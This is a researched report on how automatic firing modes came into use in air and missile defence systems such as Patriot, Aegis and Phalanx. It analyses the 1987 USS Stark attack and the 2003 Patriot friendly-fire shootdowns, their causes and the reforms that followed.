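| Approve each shot | 100 seconds for all ten | Each target for 10 seconds, but only six of them | Nothing fires |
| Veto automatic shots | None | At most two targets before launch | The weapon fires at all ten |
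| Approve a group during the attack | 20 seconds | The group as a whole | Nothing fires |
| Approve a class of targets in advance | None during the attack | The rule | The weapon fires at everything that fits |

Crews can combine these methods. They might approve a class of missile in advance for a sector facing the enemy, but still approve each shot in a sector that airliners use.

### When people are not the bottleneck

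Automating the firing decision gains little if something else, such as the number of interceptors, limits the defence. One person taking 10 seconds per target could judge 42 of the drones in the first table before time ran out. A battery with eight interceptors that fires two at each drone can engage only four. Its crew would have more than a minute and a half for each, and it would be better to use that time to choose the most dangerous drones than to fire sooner.

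The defence of Israel in April 2024 was similar. The 12 American fighters took up to 20 minutes to use up their missiles, or up to 2.7 minutes per missile for each jet. Deciding faster would mainly have made the missiles run out sooner. When the jets ran out, they passed their target data to their replacements, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

Faster decisions would have helped even less at Al Tanf, where the garrison's launcher took 45 minutes to reload after each drone. Cutting the decision from 10 seconds to 2 would have shortened that cycle by about 0.3%. The launcher also did not work when it detected a friendly aircraft's transponder within 10 miles, so commanders had to keep their own fighters away from the base.

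A crew can run short of time even against slow drones if it sees them late. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Iranian-designed drones drop below 100 feet near a defended area, which keeps them hidden from ground radars until they are close. If a crew first sees them 5 km away, it has 27 seconds to judge them under the earlier assumptions, enough for two. A large enough swarm can overwhelm one decision-maker even if the crew sees it early. One person could judge fewer than half of 100 drones first seen at 25 km.

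### Adding crews

A military can also keep human approval and assign more people to it. If each person has T usable seconds and needs s seconds per decision, c people working separately can judge c × T/s targets, with T/s rounded down. Two officers could judge 12 subsonic missiles in a minute, which covers all ten in the example. A third officer would then help only if the ship had more interceptors ready. Judging 100 such missiles would take 17 officers.

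Extra people help only if they have the authority to fire and know what the others are doing. Otherwise two crews may shoot at one missile while another gets through. Sharing a picture of the sky is difficult. Bath notes that units use different rules to number and identify tracks, and that networks deliver data late or with gaps. When ships coordinate, the gains can be large. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, ships that shared targets needed fewer and slower weapons to match the protection of ships working alone.

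But more people can't make a single decision faster. Ten officers could each take one of ten supersonic missiles, but each would have only 13 seconds. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, adding another ten officers won't help. The crew needs to detect the missiles sooner. Ousborne expected that an infrared sensor watching the horizon would, in some conditions, detect small supersonic missiles at nearly twice the range of the radars then in use. Radar on an aircraft can detect them farther away still, because its height lets it see past the ship's horizon. If the aircraft reported the 850-metre-per-second missiles at 50 km instead of 25, the officers would have 42 seconds instead of 13, and each could give two missiles a full 15-second check.

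## How automatic firing modes came into service

The first air defence computers tracked aircraft and left the firing to people. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, traces the American effort to two threats: the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, when Japanese pilots flew their aircraft into US ships, and the prospect of an atomic attack on the United States by air. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE turned reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators gave the order to engage.

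Guided missiles gave computers more to do. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that once radar directed a ship's anti-aircraft weapons, crews could no longer control the steps from detection to engagement by hand. The radar and missile needed constant corrections that only a computer could calculate fast enough, though people could still decide whether to fire.

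### Safeguard

Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, automated much more. It was the country's first operational defence against ballistic missiles, and Hawley describes it as near-autonomous. Once people had authorised an engagement, the computer ran it. Operators could still overrule the computer but supervised it only loosely.

This arrangement suited Safeguard, which was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Airliners don't fly that high, so the computer was unlikely to mistake one for a warhead. A warhead that got through would also do so much damage that commanders could accept a large risk of firing by mistake.

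### Patriot and the Scuds of 1991

Patriot operates much lower, in airspace that it shares with airliners and friendly jets. Its semi-automatic mode, in which the crew approves each shot, was only slightly more automated than Hawk, an earlier Army missile system. The automatic mode was a much bigger step. Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the system's engagement logic came from, and the engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard.

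Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. A crew that selects it can still stop an engagement, but has few other chances to influence how the computer chooses and engages targets. Patriot's operators need such chances far more than Safeguard's did, because they face many more objects that the computer could misclassify or misidentify.

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore told crews in its first guidance not to use the mode.

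That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scuds, which were crude short-range ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onwards had given Patriot a limited ability to stop such missiles. Hawley thinks the crews had to use automatic mode, because engaging even a single ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part directly.

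Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot destroyed, and Hawley doesn't address the question. There were also anecdotal reports that automatic mode had almost caused friendly fire. The Army still came out of the war very confident in Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode. It also began using less experienced crews and giving them less training.

The Army had advised against automatic mode because the computer was unreliable at recognising friendly aircraft, and even complete success against Scuds would have been poor evidence that it could do so. In 1992 Hawley urged the developers of the system and its training, without success, to be cautious with automatic mode. He also wrote an unpublished paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets.

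### Aegis and rules written in advance

The US Navy designed Aegis to survive a mass attack. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis missile defence programme, described the original threat in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a public interview from 2021. Soviet warships and bombers would launch many anti-ship missiles at an aircraft carrier and its escorts, timed to arrive almost simultaneously. Live-fire failures in the 1960s had helped convince the Navy that its existing weapons could not cope. *AEGIS* (2022), a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, traces the effort back further, to the kamikazes and the first anti-ship missiles.

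Wayne Meyer, the naval officer who led the Aegis programme, set out five principles in a January 1973 briefing. The system had to work in rough seas and under jamming, react quickly, carry enough firepower, almost never break down, and cover a wide area. Druggan said the need to react quickly led to automation. The first Aegis ship, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) puts the radar's capacity at more than 100 targets. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each of 100 tracks would need almost 17 minutes to look at them all once.

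Aegis crews control the automation through doctrine, the rules that officers write before an attack. Separate sets of rules cover what the screens display, how the system identifies tracks and when it uses weapons. The crew also chooses one of four settings for how much the computer may do by itself. The table lists these settings as Druggan describes them.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
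|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves the engagement to the crew | Takes every step |
| Semi-Auto | Suggests an action | Decides whether to take it |
| Auto | Prepares the engagement up to the point of launch, and in some cases launches | Sets the rules and can keep the final approval |
| Auto-Special | Runs the whole engagement, including the launch | Sets the rules and supervises |

The crew also controls a switch with a firing and a non-firing position, and no missile leaves the ship while it is in the non-firing position. Suppose the officers have written a rule for tracks that approach from the north at low altitude and more than 500 knots, and have chosen Auto-Special. If a track fits the rule while the switch is in the firing position, the ship launches without anyone approving the launch.

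Druggan said the Navy uses Auto-Special only in certain situations. He also stressed that the captain is accountable for every weapon the ship fires, whichever setting the crew has chosen, because an officer can't blame an algorithm for a mishap. This accountability gives captains a strong reason to write the rules carefully, but they still have no extra time to notice when a friendly aircraft matches one of them.

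Aegis gives its crew finer control than Patriot's automatic mode does, letting officers limit automatic fire to a narrow class of tracks and judge everything else themselves. Work writes that both systems can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Hawley's account of Patriot is less reassuring, because a crew that may be able to change modes in a moment still has to recognise that the computer is about to make a mistake.

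### Phalanx and the attack on USS Stark

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied anti-ship missiles. According to Bode and Watts, the sinking made navies particularly worried that their defences reacted too slowly, and the United States developed the Phalanx gun in response. Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, has its own radar and is a ship's last defence against sea-skimming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so a person has almost no time to approve the shot.

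The crew makes its main decision earlier, when it chooses whether to put the gun in automatic mode. Britain also uses the gun, and a government spokesman told the House of Lords in 2014 that a person had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. That statement is compatible with automatic fire if switching on the mode counts as authorisation.

The 1987 attack on USS Stark showed what can happen when a crew leaves its Phalanx gun off. The American frigate, which had one Phalanx, was patrolling the Persian Gulf on 17 May during the Iran-Iraq War when an Iraqi fighter hit it with two Exocet sea-skimming missiles, killing 37 sailors. The times below come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

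| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:00 | An American radar aircraft warns Stark of the approaching fighter |
| 20:58 | Stark's own radar detects it 130 km away |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send a standard radio warning, and the officer in charge of the watch says "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship from 60 km away, but the watch misses the turn |
| 21:07 | The fighter launches its first missile from 42 km away |
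| 21:08 | The crew radios the pilot and puts Phalanx in standby, and the pilot launches the second missile |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The U.S. Navy completed a formal investigation in June 1987 and released a redacted copy in 2018. It found that Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. Nobody was at the weapons control officer's post when the fighter began its attack run. The technician assigned to Phalanx had left on personal business. The crew armed the launchers for chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar, only seconds before the first impact.

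The attack on USS Stark is a good argument for automatic fire, because a gun in automatic mode does not depend on anyone recognising the attack in time. American commanders in the Gulf wanted to avoid firing rashly at Iraqi aircraft, since Iraq was close to being an ally. But an automatic gun would have posed little risk to the Iraqi pilot, because the watch expected the fighter to pass about 7 km from the ship and Phalanx is effective only to a couple of kilometres. The usual objection to automatic fire is that it might shoot down a friendly aircraft, so the case for automating a short-range gun is much stronger than the case for automating a long-range missile system such as Patriot.

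Phalanx might still have failed, because the missiles may have approached along the edge of the area that the gun could not cover, and the gun was overdue for a calibration check. The U.S. Naval Institute concludes that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic mode and turned the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship had not manoeuvred into a position from which Phalanx could fire. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the watch, and both left the service.

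The attack on Stark is weak evidence that large numbers force people out of firing decisions. The ship faced one aircraft and two missiles, more than an hour after the first warning. The first missile was in the air for about two minutes. Under the earlier assumptions for a subsonic missile first seen at 25 km, one officer could have judged six missiles.

The crew's expectations did more harm than any lack of time. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship, and the watch assumed this one would fly past too. The operator of the equipment that detects missile radars had turned off its audible alarm because it sounded too often. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had a similar encounter with an Iraqi fighter. Its crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile onto the launcher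 and armed the chaff, all without automatic fire. Coontz had the easier task because that fighter never turned towards the ship, but its crew had prepared for an attack before knowing whether one was coming.

The crew would also have had to expect trouble to use automatic mode, because someone had to switch it on. A commander can solve this by ordering ships to keep the gun on automatic in dangerous waters, but then has to judge in advance which waters are dangerous. The following year, the crew of another American warship in the Gulf, USS Vincennes, made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner.

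### How far these systems have spread

Other countries fielded similar weapons at about the same time. Bode and Watts date the French Crotale missile system to 1978 and the Soviet AK-630M naval gun to 1979, and note that modernised versions of both can run automatically. By 2017 manufacturers had built more than 850 Phalanx guns for over 20 countries. Bode and Watts cite an estimate of about 2,000 short-range ship defences of all makes, in more than 45 countries.

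*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that at least 89 countries operate "automatic" or "semi-automatic" air defences. Because the total combines both types, it does not show how many countries have systems that can fire without a person's approval. The 28 systems that Bode and Watts catalogued belong to at least 60 countries. Eleven are short-range defences, eleven protect a wider area and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles. The researchers chose them partly to cover the leading developers of autonomous weapons and systems involved in well-known accidents, so they are not a representative sample.

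Several systems in the catalogue leave people very little time to act. Bode and Watts report that five of the short-range defences, in automatic mode, take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's long-range S-400 takes an estimated 9 to 10 seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People who helped design India's missile defence have said it is so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception.

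These figures describe what the systems can do, and much of the information comes from manufacturers' marketing. Armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders usually can't tell how often crews use automatic mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites the older Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems as weapons in service that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

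Iron Dome is a more recent example. Israel has used it since 2011 against short-range rockets, which armed groups can make cheaply and fire in large salvos. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so the defenders can ignore those heading for open ground.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have disagreed about how much control people have over automatic defences such as Iron Dome and Phalanx. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that people could at most accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that both systems were under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions rather than people and let a person override them. Bode and Watts side with the earlier criticism. The limits still reduce the harm from a mistake, since firing at a harmless rocket wastes an interceptor, while shooting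 down an airliner kills everyone aboard.

### Numbers, speed and borrowed software

The evidence that saturation led to automatic fire is strongest for Aegis. Druggan and Work both give large raids as the reason, and Meyer's principles of quick reaction and greater firepower address that threat. Their accounts call for some caution because Druggan and Work are American officials explaining their own side's choices decades later. But Young, writing in 1992, also describes Aegis as a highly automated answer to a worsening threat from anti-ship missiles.

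In two of the other cases, Phalanx and Patriot, the speed of incoming missiles explains the automatic mode better than their number does. Adding crews would not have helped, because a single sea-skimming missile leaves a Phalanx crew only seconds to respond and, if Hawley is right, a single Scud was enough to make Patriot's semi-automatic mode inadequate.

The origin of Patriot's automatic mode is less clear. Hawley writes that Patriot had the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War situations. He also writes in the same paper that the need to withstand saturation attacks led to it "in a sense". These explanations can both be true, since the Army may have wanted an automatic mode because it feared a mass attack, and then reused one designed for a nuclear war in space because it was available. However, the evidence that Patriot inherited Safeguard's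 logic is one engineer's remark to Hawley.

There is little sign that militaries adopted automatic firing modes to save crew. Watermolen writes that automation in Aegis minimises its dependence on operators, but presents this as a way to react almost instantly. Young expected more automation to come with heavier workloads for operators. An Aegis ship carries about 300 sailors, while the Aegis missile defence site in Romania runs with about 33 at a time. Druggan said this was because the site has a single mission and no engines, torpedoes or helicopter to look after. The Army cut Patriot training after it had begun to rely on automatic mode, so the cuts can't have been the reason for building it.

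Cheap weapons also played little part before Iron Dome. The Soviet Union needed bombers and warships to launch its raids, and Safeguard was built to stop nuclear missiles. These expensive weapons left defenders little time to respond. The early history therefore supports the link between time pressure and automatic fire, but evidence that cheap drones and missiles have the same effect has to come from more recent wars.

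## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. In both shootdowns, the soldiers believed a Patriot display that wrongly showed the aircraft as an incoming missile.

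The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assignment to shoot down aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days. Iraq flew no aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, so any warplane on a Patriot screen was friendly.

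Some crews had seen false missiles on their screens before the war began. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) recounts an incident from a Texas television crew's time embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews had no way to practise telling them from real ones.

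### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second was descending through about 5,500 metres when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

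The computer had wrongly classified the jet as a missile partly because its software defined missiles so broadly. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter.

IFF should have corrected the mistake, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the flight and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any queries during the mission. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF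 equipment, Mode 1 would not have helped either, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

The crew also lacked most of the information that might have made them doubt what their screen showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The planners of the Tornado's return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

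According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds, which may have been too short to wait for another look at the track, as a minute would have allowed. The British account also describes the crew as making the decision and launching the missile, which suggests that the computer did not fire by itself.

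US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the broken IFF. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the IFF had failed but listed it as one of eight contributory factors.

### The F-16

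On 24 March, the day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 48 km south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, according to Fox News. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) quotes a defence official as saying that nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. The Defense Science Board says the Americans in the air had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

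Other pilots had similar encounters. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* cites the analyst Lambeth, who reported that several aircrews had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call radar aircraft for help when a Patriot locked on to them. Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, named the Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

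### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted each target checked again before a battery fired. Hawley writes that the commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. This did not change the firing mode, which is a separate setting.

| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | The battery fires if a person approves the shot |
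| Automatic | Nothing fires | The battery fires unless a person stops it |

With its launchers on standby, a battery in automatic mode could keep tracking and selecting targets without firing. Nothing else prevented it from firing, so if someone returned the launchers to ready while the computer was tracking a target it had classified as a missile, the battery would fire.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. According to a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and decided that the missile was heading for it. Each report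 made the soldiers at all three places more confident that the track was a missile.

They had less evidence than they thought, because the reports were not independent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If the radars themselves caused the error, a second report did little to confirm the first.

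The officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his jet in less than 10 seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

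The standby rule was meant to give people another chance to decide whether to fire, but it made the last decision depend on a control that soldiers did not think of as a trigger. Aegis ships have a somewhat similar switch, described in the previous section, but it is a normal part of how their crews control the system. Patriot's commanders introduced the standby rule during a war, and at least one senior operator misjudged how it interacted with automatic mode.

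Accounts of the shootdown disagree about whether anyone knowingly chose to fire. The Washington Post says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The Central Command summary quoted by NBC News says only that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account. It also fits the account of Riggs, whose Army sources said the order started an automated launch. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, which found that an operator had approved the computer's recommendation without independently checking the available information. If that is right, a person was in the loop but approved the recommendation unthinkingly. The matter may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders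 were working.

Accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Central Command concluded that the soldiers had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. According to Hawley's later account, electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no object, and the interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. If so, even perfect IFF might not have saved White, because a query directed at an empty patch of sky would get no answer.

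Other Patriot crews saw the same kind of false missile and held their fire. Riggs's sources said that a battery about 160 km farther south was ordered to launch at White's wingman, whose jet had also changed to a missile symbol. The officers there had more time because they were farther back, and they waited to examine the flight data. The battery that had fired could have checked the track's speed by pressing a key, but the missiles launched before anyone did. The next day, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the 15 missiles were really friendly aircraft.

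### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board investigated Patriot's performance and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Iraq's missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991, which made them easier to hit.

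The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

1. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". It had done badly in many exercises too, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support for a proper fix. It wanted the military to repair the system and also set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft.
2. The main air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. In practice, a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion.
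3. Patriot's operating method did not suit the war. The protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine missiles amid 41,000 friendly sorties, a ratio that the board rounded to 4,000 to one.

For the third problem, the board recommended involving operators more, which would require new software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder because Patriot would have to deal with missiles and enemy aircraft at the same time.

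The F/A-18 shootdown complicates the case for sharing more data. Better links would probably have helped the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado, but the soldiers who shot down White were in contact with one another, and their shared mistake made them more certain. Links between units help most when they provide different kinds of evidence, such as a flight plan or a track from another type of radar.

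### Why two mistakes made up 18% of engagements

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the war. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2017 paper wrongly calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements". The Defense Science Board and Hawley's own 2007 report both count nine, and Patriot never labelled the Tornado a ballistic missile. Ding's figure of 25%, or 3 in 12, includes the F-16, although Patriot never fired at it.

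The 18% figure is a share of the shots Patriot took, not a friendly aircraft's chance of being destroyed. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds like a very low error rate.

The two figures are compatible because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. Let e be the chance that a friendly sortie leads to a wrongful shot, F the number of friendly sorties and M the number of real missiles engaged. The expected number of wrongful shots is eF, and their share of all engagements is

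eF / (eF + M)

With an error rate of one in 20,000 and 41,000 sorties, eF is about two. The table shows what happens if the number of missiles changes and everything else stays the same.

| Real missiles engaged | Wrongful shots | Wrongful share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

Two friendly aircraft are lost in every row, so a heavier attack does not make automatic fire any safer for pilots, but it does increase the benefit of firing automatically. Suppose, for illustration, that having crews check every target would save both aircraft but let one missile in ten through. About one missile would get through in an attack of nine, and 90 in an attack of 900. A commander might reasonably risk losing two jets to stop 90 missiles, but would find that risk much harder to justify for one.

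According to Riggs, intelligence officers had told the Patriot battalion to expect chemical warheads near Karbala. Commanders also had to choose a mode before they knew how many missiles Iraq would fire. These were fair reasons to start the war in automatic mode, but they became weaker as the days passed with few missiles fired and one friendly aircraft already lost.

The calculation also shows why a crew should interpret the same symbol differently in different wars. A track that looks like a missile almost certainly is one when 900 real missiles are arriving, but the crew has much more reason to suspect an error when there are only a handful. In Iraq, the symbol was probably wrong most of the time. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Iraq fired at least 15 missiles that Patriot could track, of which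 the batteries engaged nine and let six fall because of where they were heading. Even 200 false tracks alongside 15 real missiles would make the symbol wrong 93% of the time. This estimate is rough because several radars could report the same object, but it suggests that crews rejected nearly all the false missiles they saw, and that the two shootdowns were the exceptions.

An average error rate of one in 20,000 would also be hard to detect in testing. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 5% chance of producing at least one wrongful shot. Testers would need about 60,000 flights, more than coalition aircraft flew in the whole war, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. But real errors are not spread evenly across flights. A Tornado with broken IFF descending towards a Patriot battery was in far more danger than the average aircraft, and a test that recreated those conditions could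 have revealed the problem much sooner.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the Army did not teach crews about it.

### Training, isolation or software

Hawley thinks the main causes were too much trust in automation and too little training. The Army's culture encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Its inexperienced crews learned through fixed drills. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader's complaint about the simulated battles: "all it trains you to do is just react". The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal to leave to crews with such limited training.

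The British board, by contrast, described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". It criticised the training itself for focusing on generic threats instead of those in Iraq, and for not teaching crews to recognise false alarms. The two boards may have disagreed less than it appears, since a crew can meet every requirement of a training programme whose requirements are too low.

Ding traces the shootdowns further back, to how the Pentagon bought the software. Raytheon developed Patriot under the "waterfall" model, in which a contractor settles the requirements, designs and builds the system, and leaves most testing until the end. By the time soldiers try it and find problems, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that more experienced operators would not have made the shootdowns much less likely, because the identification problems left them too little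 time and information to overrule the computer.

The crews that held their fire had the same software, and some avoided a shootdown by taking more time or trusting the screen less, which is evidence against Ding's argument. The British finding that the Patriot crew had a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado also weakens it. But Hawley's figure of less than 10 seconds strengthens it, since even an expert can't gather much new information that quickly.

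Ding gives a good explanation of why the known faults were still there in 2003. Better training alone would not have removed them. Hawley largely agrees and makes the same criticism of the waterfall model. They disagree mainly about how much a well-trained crew could have done with the system it had.

They also differ on how predictable the second shootdown was. Ding treats the false tracks behind it as a fairly unpredictable interaction between radars, but Riggs reports that soldiers in Jordan and Kuwait had seen and reported such tracks before the invasion. The engineers may not have understood the cause, but commanders had enough warning to tell every crew to be suspicious of them.

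No single remedy would clearly have prevented both shootdowns.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Would have prevented the shot, according to the British board | Might not have helped if the track matched no aircraft |
| Better links between units | Would probably have helped the crew recognise the jet | Linked units had already reinforced one another's mistake |
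| More time before firing | The computer would probably have reclassified the jet | A battery with more time spared White's wingman |
| Semi-automatic mode | Might have changed little, since the crew seem to have chosen to fire | Would have separated getting ready from firing, on Hawley's account |

More time looks the most promising of these, but it is also what a crew lacks in a saturation attack.

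Investigators disagreed about individual blame as well. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the officer had done what the Army trained its crews to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

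### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the operations of Patriot units in Iraq, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission. Patriot did not fire again during the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, so the coalition never found out what harm the restriction might have done. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

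By December 2004, the U.S. Army had also added satellite radios to battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks from different sources, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. Britain's inquiry led to recommendations for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's IFF failed and an IFF check with a controller after every take-off.

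Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out why operators had trusted the system so completely. In October 2004, its researchers recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and develop more expert crews. The Army then experimented with a larger command post, like the combat centre on an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement.

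In 2006 the Army tested the new command post together with a major software upgrade intended to fix many of the problems from Iraq. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the required standard of performance. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. Army evaluators concluded that current training could not prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system. But these findings were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

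By 2017, Hawley saw some progress. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added more oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot. Instructors used scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught crews how to question the computer's labels. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When a test departed from the script, crews sometimes made the same mistakes.

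Sharing tracking data also remains difficult. According to a 2026 commentary in Defense Daily on the war with Iran, coalition partners ran their national air defences in parallel, and none could see all the others' tracks quickly or clearly enough to coordinate their fire.

The Army has since limited when crews may use automatic mode. According to Brookings, the Army's 2020 manual requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic. The manual-fire rule gives a friendly jet more protection as long as the computer identifies it as an aircraft. The rule might not have protected either of the jets lost in 2003, because the screen showed one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

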